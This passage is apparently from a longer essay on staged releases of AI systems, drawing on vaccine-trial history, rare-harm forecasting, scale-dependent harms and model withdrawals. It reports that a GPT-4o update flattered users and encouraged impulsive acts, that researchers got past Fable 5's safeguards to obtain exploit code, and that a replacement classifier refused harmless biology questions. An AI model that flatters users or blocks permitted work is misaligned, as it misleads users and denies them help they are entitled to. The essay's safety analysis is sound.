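RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The US licensed it in August 1998, after about 7,000 infants had received it in trials. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes an early hint of harm. In 27 trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants on a placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Even if the vaccines had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group by chance 39% of the time. The product leaflet listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and government advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

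By June 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. A full course was three doses, so at least 500,000 infants had been exposed, about 70 times as many as in the vaccine's trials. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, by early July. Chance alone would produce 14–16 cases within a week of that many doses, and only 11 of the reported cases clearly occurred within a week of a dose.

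The count was therefore no higher than expected, but such systems miss many cases, so CDC looked for more evidence in Minnesota and in a Californian health plan. In the week after a dose, the rate was 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years in Minnesota, based on three infants, and 314 in the Californian plan, based on one. Both rates were about six times the usual rate in New York. Despite the small numbers, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, because the evidence from all three sources was consistent and the next rotavirus season was months away in most of the country.

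Larger investigations then found that the risk of obstruction rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose. CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. At that rate, 500,000 vaccinated infants would have had 50–100 extra obstructions. An intermediate stage of 35,000 infants, five times the number in RotaShield's trials, would have had three to seven.

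Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, on about that scale. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains how the company chose the trial's size. Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo, and could add groups of 10,000 up to a maximum of 100,000. Even with 60,000, it expected only about eight obstructions within 42 days of a dose if the vaccine was harmless. With eight cases, the vaccine would pass only if no more than four were in the vaccinated group.

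Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and a safety board could stop the trial as soon as vaccinated infants had significantly more cases. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered a stop 85–91% of the time, while a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time.

The trial eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* reports six cases among vaccinated infants and five among those given the placebo within 42 days. This result met Merck's criterion.

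GSK's rival vaccine, Rotarix, went through a similar trial of 63,225 infants (Ruiz-Palacios, Pérez-Schael and colleagues, 2006, *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis*).

Even trials of this size missed a smaller risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) examined nearly 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq and found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received a first dose. At that rate, Merck's trial would have produced half an extra case on average. Pooling trials did not reveal the risk either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 participants and counted 37 cases among vaccinated infants and 37 among those given a placebo.

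### When there are plenty of users

The largest AI companies can observe many users even in a small stage. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. For a product with a billion users, a 1% stage is ten million people, nearly 300 times as many as received RotaTeq in Merck's trial. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, there would be a thousand cases in that stage, but the company could still miss the harm if nobody recognised the cases or connected them with the product.

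OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how hard that connection is to make. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

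These figures estimate how many users show signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would have been ill anyway, and some may use ChatGPT because they are in distress. The figures could be just as high even if ChatGPT helped most of these users.

The prevalences are uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would flag 0.05% of users even if nobody was ill, which is most of the estimated 0.07%.

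A randomised comparison can show whether an update makes things worse. By the rule of thumb for canary releases, detecting a 10% rise from 0.07% takes about 2.3 million users in each group, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily find. But this would only compare one version of ChatGPT with another, so researchers also need a group that doesn't use ChatGPT to learn how it affects people.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants stopped using AI. Relative to the control group, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The time they had spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. One would expect this pattern from a slow harm, though people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

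The results of short studies are less consistent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day and found no overall effect on loneliness. In a four-week study described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used a chatbot more heavily ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have caused the heavy use. None of these results establishes a slow harm, but a three-week trial is too short to rule one out.

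### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. This behaviour was common enough to appear in a small test, but OpenAI's tests did not measure it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing an update. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat quality and personality. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the old version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly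 off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The small test then relied partly on the same kind of rating to evaluate the update. Testing it on ten times as many users would have measured its popularity more precisely without showing that the popularity resulted from the sycophancy.

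OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the update for about five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, mentions 500 million weekly users.

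The release took one day and OpenAI took about three to recognise the problem, so everyone had the update before the company knew it was faulty. Holding the update at a small stage for longer would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for the right signs. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when its metrics are good.

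### Forecasting rare answers

For harms that consist of a single bad answer, developers can learn more from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it will show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A test that asks each query once records only a pass or a failure, so it usually can't distinguish a query with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with no chance.

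The researchers estimate this probability, p, for every test query. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word fragment, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest scores should behave. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For many distributions, the score of Q(n) rises in an approximately straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n. This is equivalent to

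−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

where the fit determines c and b.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries.

| n | Elicitation probability that one query in n reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If testers asked each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly see no harmful answer. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. Adding up the risk from all 100,000 gives about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer. Testers using the rule of three, which takes into account only that the 1,000 queries were clean, could not rule out an average of 300 harmful answers across the 100,000.

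Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

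Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors changed them little in absolute terms, but small probabilities still matter to a developer who expects billions of queries.

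The largest deployments in these tests were about a thousand times the size of the test set, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change. The assumption that the mix of queries stays the same would fail if a criminal adapted to the model's refusals or if the rate of a harm rose with the number of users.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with fewer sampled answers when many different answers would be harmful. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each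 of those, the original's elicitation probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers.

The same researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but when asked each one 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a test of one wording is weak evidence about others. Angell and colleagues also use extreme-value theory to predict the risk from untested requests.

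### Replaying past conversations

Developers can look for more ordinary misbehaviour by having a new model answer old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages a day.

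A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces. This method would still miss failures that arise only with a new ability.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool use. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But each replay of a ChatGPT conversation covers only one reply, so the replays can't show what months of conversation do to a person.

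### Step size and hold time

The table shows what each kind of evidence can support. Each row covers only one harm, so the smallest permitted step and the longest wait across all rows apply.

| Evidence | Step size | Hold time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stage, for a rare harm that is easy to recognise | Limited by k, which stays small without strong prior confidence | Long enough for the harm to appear and for someone to report it |
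| Random comparison, for a problem that already exists without the new version | Can be large once the groups are big enough to rule out an unacceptable rise | At least as long as the harm takes to develop |
| Extreme-value forecast, for rare harmful answers | About 100 times the test set, if ten times the forecast risk would still be acceptable | None after testing |
| Replay, for misbehaviour more common than 1 in 200,000 messages | Can replace a small first stage, with a margin for forecasting errors | None after testing |
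| Lead group, for a slow harm | Can be large if the lead group is big enough to show the harm | Longer than it takes to recognise the harm and withdraw the product |

A lead group is a random sample of users who start well before everyone else and keep their access. Suppose 30,000 people get a new feature in January and the public gets it in April. If the feature harms one user in 10,000 after six months, the lead group will probably include a case in July, when the public has had the feature for only three months. If the company needs a month to recognise the harm and withdraw the feature, it can still protect the public by doing so before they reach six months of use.

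The hold time in this example is three months, although the harm takes six. This works only if people who stop early escape the harm. If three months of use can cause an injury that appears later, the lead group has to stay ahead by the full six months plus the time needed to respond. And if the harm resembles a common problem such as loneliness, the company also needs a control group, and both groups may have to be much larger.

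AI models are often replaced before a lead group could finish such a long test. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, so a group that spent six months with one version would be testing a model that others had stopped using. A lead group would be more useful for features that carry over from one version to the next, such as memory of past conversations or an always-on agent.

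## Harms that grow faster than the number of users

With a scale-dependent harm, the rate per user rises as more people use the system. If a team measures that rate at a small stage and multiplies it by the number of users at a larger one, its forecast will be too low, even if the measurement was perfect. The same method works for a rare harm whose rate stays constant, although the team needs a large stage to find it.

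Suppose each user suffers 1 + 50p units of harm, where p is the share of the population that has the system. The table shows the result in a population of one million.

| Share with access | Harm per user | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| 2% | 2 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 6 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 26 | 13 million |
| 100% | 51 | 51 million |

If a team measured 1.5 units of harm per user in a 1% stage and assumed that rate would hold, it would expect 1.5 million units after a full release. The true figure is 34 times as high. For the same reason, Li and colleagues' method for phased releases often exceeded its harm budget when harm per user rose from stage to stage.

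Expanding by the same ratio at each step also becomes riskier as the release grows. Doubling the users from 1% to 2% of the population multiplies the total harm by 2.7, while doubling them from 50% to 100% multiplies it by 3.9. A team that wanted each step to no more than double the total harm could increase the number of users by 65% when the release covers 1% of the population, but by only 42% when it covers 50%.

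### A shared resource fills up

Suppose a group of volunteers can assess 20 reports of software flaws a week. They can keep up if 20 people each send one report a week, but with 30 people the backlog grows by ten reports a week, and after a year a new report has to wait 26 weeks. After the first week the wait is only half a week, so a short stage would give little warning of the later delays.

Maintainers of open-source software now face a problem of this kind. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. Anthropic's public count for 22 May, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), was 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received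 about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic's own reviewers could not keep up either. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them.

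VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher count, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that maintainers had published patches for 629 flaws, only 217 of which were listed as "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. The figure of 217 therefore understates the repairs, but most of the reported flaws remain unpatched on either count.

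This does not prove that Glasswing's growth from 50 to 200 organisations caused the backlog. Anthropic's list covers flaws the company reported to open-source projects, not those partners found in their own products. Patches also take time, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%.

The effects of overload are clearer at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week. In October 2026, Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), described a period of about ten a day, roughly 20 times as many. The team responded by handling all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, which puts curl's users at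 greater risk whether or not they use AI. Because many people with many different AI tools send the reports, no single company could have foreseen the overload from its own early stage of release.

### Users affect one another

LinkedIn tested a feature that gave advertisers better information for choosing which members see their advertisements. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that members with the feature saw more advertisements than those without it, but that the gap shrank as more members got it. Advertisers' budgets had hardly changed, so members with the feature were increasingly competing with one another.

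Suppose advertisers pay for 1,000 views among 100 members, and the feature makes a member twice as likely to be chosen for each view. If one member has it, that member gets 19.8 views and each of the others gets 9.9. If everyone has it, everyone gets ten, as before. Comparing members in a 1% stage would suggest that the feature doubles a member's views, although a full release would leave everyone's views unchanged.

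In this case a benefit shrank, but other interactions can make an effect grow, as when people comment more because their friends do. A small stage could then understate a harm such as harassment, because few of the early users' friends would have the new feature.

### Many copies fail together

In the CrowdStrike outage, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If one office computer crashes, a technician can repair it while its user borrows another. If every computer in the office crashes, nobody has one to lend and the technician has a long queue. The chance that the update crashes a given computer may be the same, but each crash does more harm when many computers crash at once.

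Copies of a program can also prolong one another's failures. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes computer systems that stay overloaded after the original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) later found such failures in public incident reports from organisations of many sizes.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle ten requests a second. The server keeps up with its clients' normal load of 9.5 requests a second. If a client gets no answer within nine seconds, it sends the request again, up to three times.

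The researchers then raise the rate to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. The queue grows to about 100 requests, which take the server about ten seconds to process. By the time the server answers a request, the client has given up and sent another, so much of the server's work is wasted. When the rate of new requests returns to 9.5 a second, the retries keep the queue full for at least another 600 seconds. Without them, the queue would gradually empty. Reducing new requests to eight a second lets the server recover quickly.

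A release can pass its checks at 95% of a server's capacity and then fail after a brief surge in use. Returning to the previous stage may not end the failure, because the system may recover only when use falls below that stage's level.

Many copies of an AI agent that follow the same rule for retrying failed actions could overload a service in this way, even though each retry would be reasonable if only one agent made it. However, this research concerns ordinary servers and clients, and AI agents might react in more varied ways.

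### Attackers turn to a larger target

Preparing an attack can cost the same whether there are a thousand potential victims or a million. Suppose an attack on a browser agent costs $50,000 to develop, and the attacker expects to steal an average of 50 cents per user. The attack is profitable only if the agent has more than 100,000 users. The attacker could expect to steal only $500 from a pilot with 1,000 users, so even a long pilot might end without any such attacks.

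If AI tools cut the cost of preparing the attack to $500, the pilot itself would become a target. The number of users at which attackers become interested can therefore change during a release, even if the product stays the same.

Attackers seem to be selective. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This fits the economic argument but does not show that attackers choose targets by their number of users, since they may also ignore flaws that are hard to exploit or already patched.

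### Testing whether users affect one another

Han and colleagues developed tests that use results from several stages of a release to detect interference, where one person's access affects another person's outcome.

The simplest test compares people who had a new feature both when 10% of users had it and when 25% did with people who had it at neither stage. It pairs each person in the first group with one in the second and calculates the difference in their outcomes at each stage. If people don't affect one another, the differences should be similar at both stages, apart from chance.

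To check whether a change is larger than chance would produce, the researchers randomly swap the two stages' results within each pair, recalculate the average change, and repeat this many times. If few of the shuffled results show a change as large as the real one, interference is likely. In the 1 + 50p example, if only users are harmed, the average difference rises from 6 units at 10% to 13.5 at 25%.

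The test can miss a harm that falls equally on everyone. Suppose the system does one unit of harm to each user, and an overloaded public service does another 50p units to every person, whether or not they use the system, where p is the share of people who use it. The difference between users and non-users is one unit at every stage, so the test doesn't detect the growing harm. After a full release, the harm would be 51 units per person.

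In another version of the test, Han and colleagues take people whose own access did not change and check whether their outcomes changed along with their friends' access. In simulations based on the friendships of 1,657 people at one college, tests that used several stages detected interference more often than a test that used only one. These tests show only that interference probably exists, so a team still has to work out how much harm a full release would do.

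### Fitting a curve to the stages

Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, use the early stages of a release to estimate its effect once everyone has access. At each stage they average the outcome over the whole population, so the average includes harm to people without the system, such as the targets of scams written with AI.

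If effects come only from groups of at most β people who have the system, the expected average outcome is a polynomial of degree at most β in p, the share of people who have it. For example, a feature for chats between up to five people might require a polynomial of degree five. A team needs outcomes at β + 1 distinct shares to determine the curve, and the share before release, zero, counts as one.

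In the example above, the average harm across the whole population is p × (1 + 50p), or p + 50p². This has degree two, so the team needs to know the harm at three shares. Harm is zero before release, 0.015 units per person at 1% and 0.040 at 2%. Only one curve of degree two fits all three points, and it correctly predicts 51 units per person at 100%. The team can make this prediction without knowing who affects whom.

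But if the team wrongly assumed a straight line, it would predict only two units from the 2% stage. Cortez and colleagues recommend a low degree when the right one is unknown, because complicated curves swing wildly outside the range of the data. For a harm that accelerates, this advice can lead to a large underestimate.

Another difficulty is that fraud might rise between two stages for reasons unrelated to the release. Cortez and colleagues suggest measuring such changes among people the release has not affected, but there may be no such people if the system puts pressure on a resource that everyone shares.

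### Why very small steps give poor estimates

If chance raised the harm measured at the 2% stage from 0.040 to 0.041, the predicted harm at full release would rise from 51 to about 56. The same error at a 50% stage, with another stage at 25%, would change the prediction by only 0.006.

The table shows how much errors grow when a team uses such measurements to predict the effect of a full release. Its figures apply when the shares are evenly spaced, starting at zero, and the errors in the measurements are independent and of the same typical size.

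| Degree of the curve | Largest share 2% | Largest share 20% | Largest share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 12,000 times | 98 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 120 billion times | 750,000 times | 2,700 times |

Cortez and colleagues describe a five-day release schedule at LinkedIn of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Together with the measurement before release, these stages give enough points to fit a curve of degree five, but the estimate would be useless unless the measurements were extraordinarily precise. Adding more stages below 20% would not solve this.

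Small early steps limit harm but make it hard to measure how harm grows with the number of users. If a team releases a system to less than 2% of users, it can detect a rise in harm per user only if the rise is steep or its measurements are very precise. Expanding to 50% would give a better estimate, but by then the release may already have caused much of the harm the team wanted to predict.

Even perfect measurements cannot detect a threshold before the release reaches it. Suppose harm is one unit per user until 30% of the population has access, and 50 units per user after that. Stages at 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% would all show one unit per user, and any sensible curve through them would predict one unit per user at 100%. Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that low-degree curves generally cannot represent thresholds. Bronson and colleagues call metastable failures outliers because "nothing in the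 past points to their possibility".

### Saturating one place first

A company can release a system to most people in one region or industry and nobody else. The overall stage stays small, but the early users mostly deal with other users, as they would after a full release. If a tool for writing legal complaints might overload local courts, releasing it to one whole county could reveal the problem, while releasing it to the same number of people spread across the country might not.

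*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) studies a version of this approach. Suppose a company can give access to only 2% of the population. It could choose a region with 4% of the population and gradually give access to half the people there. For a curve of degree two, errors would grow about tenfold instead of 12,000-fold. Because the region has only a twenty-fifth of the population, random differences between people make each measurement about five times less precise, but the final estimate is still more than 200 times more precise.

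This estimate leaves out effects that cross the region's border. Suppose 80% of the people who affect each user live in the region. Even if everyone there had access, harm per user would reach only 1 + 50 × 0.8, or 41 units, instead of 51. If all the effects between people are harmful, the estimate is always too low. A company can reduce this error by choosing a region whose residents mostly interact with one another, but people who know one another tend to be alike, so such a region may be less typical of the whole population.

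LinkedIn applies a similar idea to its advertising market, using one half to simulate a full release of a new feature and the other half to simulate no release. This is more accurate than an ordinary comparison, but LinkedIn can test only one feature at a time this way, so teams wait weeks for their turn. LinkedIn therefore uses the interference tests to decide which features most need this method.

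Releasing a system to everyone in one region or industry cannot reveal a problem that depends on worldwide use. If only banks could use a tool that finds software flaws, curl's maintainers would receive the banks' reports but not other industries'. There might also still be too few users in total to be worth attackers' effort.

### Simulating overload

A team can use a model of its system to look for a dangerous threshold before real users reach it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs et al., 2025) combines simple mathematical models with simulations and stress tests of servers. Alvaro and colleagues found that models of three or fewer servers and queues reproduced many of the problems at a large cloud company. Their mathematical model can show in milliseconds where a queue is likely to become stuck, while a single load test can take a day or more. Engineers can then use the slower tests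 to check the most worrying cases.

The mathematical model leaves out many details, so Alvaro and colleagues adjust it to match short simulations. The adjusted model can still miss a cause that nobody included. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how to prove that a system will recover from particular kinds of disruption, but predicts that researchers will keep finding new kinds.

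Before releasing an AI agent, a team could run thousands of copies of it against a simulated website or payment service. This might reveal harmful retries or copies making the same mistake at the same time. It would reveal much less about how exhausted maintainers or real criminals would react.

### Watching the load and capping reach

The decision to take the next step can depend on the load on a shared resource as well as on the number of incidents. Suppose a server with a simple queue handles ten requests a second. When 4.75 requests arrive each second, the average response time is 0.19 seconds. Doubling the arrival rate to 9.5 raises the response time to two seconds. Clients have no reason to complain yet, but a team that monitors response times can see that another doubling would exceed the server's capacity.

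Anthropic could similarly widen access to its flaw-finding models only if maintainers can patch flaws about as fast as new reports arrive. However, a backlog of unpatched flaws is a late signal, because users who already have access keep sending reports. A team can also overlook the resource that will run out first. For example, Anthropic might add enough reviewers to check every report, but the maintainers might not have time to patch the flaws.

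If a threshold seems likely but nobody knows where it is, a company can cap the number of users or how much each one can do. The people who run the shared resource can also set a cap. Stenberg's project now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. This limit slows down a contributor who submits dozens of AI-written changes, but a thousand contributors could still have 2,000 proposals open.

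A cap by one company has the same weakness. If five AI companies each limited their users' reports to 30% of what maintainers can handle, the total could still reach 150% of capacity. To prevent that, the companies would have to agree on a shared limit, or the maintainers would have to refuse some reports.

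## Whether a step can be undone

A company can reasonably take a larger step if it can undo that step when something goes wrong. Undoing a step depends on whether the company can withdraw access, whether anyone can repair the harm already done, and whether people who have come to rely on the system can do without it.

The answers may differ for a single product. If Anthropic switched off its browser extension, most users could go back to filling in forms themselves, but any stolen money might be gone for good.

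The time needed to withdraw a release and repair the damage also matters. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but the repairs took about ten days. If harm occurs at a constant rate per user, the damage before a withdrawal is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the time the company takes to notice the problem and cut off access. For the same expected damage, a company that can do both in a day can admit seven times as many users as one that needs a week.

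### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company can withdraw access to a model within hours, even after a very large release. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched them off for every customer to comply with a US export-control order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) recounts that the White House reportedly telephoned at about 1 p.m. and demanded that the company disable both models within about an hour and a half. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

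The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to eWeek, the National Security Agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive of playing down the problem and refusing to fix it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

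The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company that may need to reverse a release for only some users must be able to identify those users before the release begins.

For customers, the main harm was interrupted work. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that its writer had to stop because older Claude models were much less accurate at it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that had built Fable into their systems to check their promises to customers and their data rules before switching to another model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology executives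 asked the government to lift the order because it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer networks. The disruption would probably have been much worse if the order had come a year after release, because customers had used Fable for only three days and still had Anthropic's older models.

Switching off the models could not take back any attack code users had already obtained. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse but does not remove the code from users' computers. In this case there may have been little harm to undo, since Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

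Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Its new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and passed them to an older model. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about blocked questions on basic biology.

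A false alarm can therefore leave users without a system for weeks, even if withdrawing it takes only an afternoon. The company may also lose customers. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, feared that the order would put people off relying on American companies and leave the market to Chinese ones. A company that expects such losses may hesitate to withdraw a system while the evidence of a problem is still uncertain, even though early withdrawal would prevent the most harm.

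### Users who would not give up GPT-4o

OpenAI fully controlled access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, yet it needed two attempts to retire the model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

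OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so that could have been as many as 900,000 people.

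Users protested again despite two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o, and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative.

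*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts about the first removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest, but the data can show only that the two occurred together. Both studies examined people who protested, so neither can show how many ordinary users depended on the model.

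Still, the first removal shows that users can make a company reverse a withdrawal, which would be dangerous if the company had withdrawn the model for being harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of GPT models' psychological safety, cites a researcher's warning that attachment strong enough to make users oppose a model's retirement is itself a safety concern. Some users also looked for ways around the retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, and OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers.

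People usually become dependent on a system gradually. A long hold time gives the company more chance to notice slow harms, but it also gives users more time to build their work and habits around the system. A company can reduce this problem by telling early users that access may end and by keeping the previous version available. Canary releases keep the previous version available automatically, because most users are still on it.

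### Published weights

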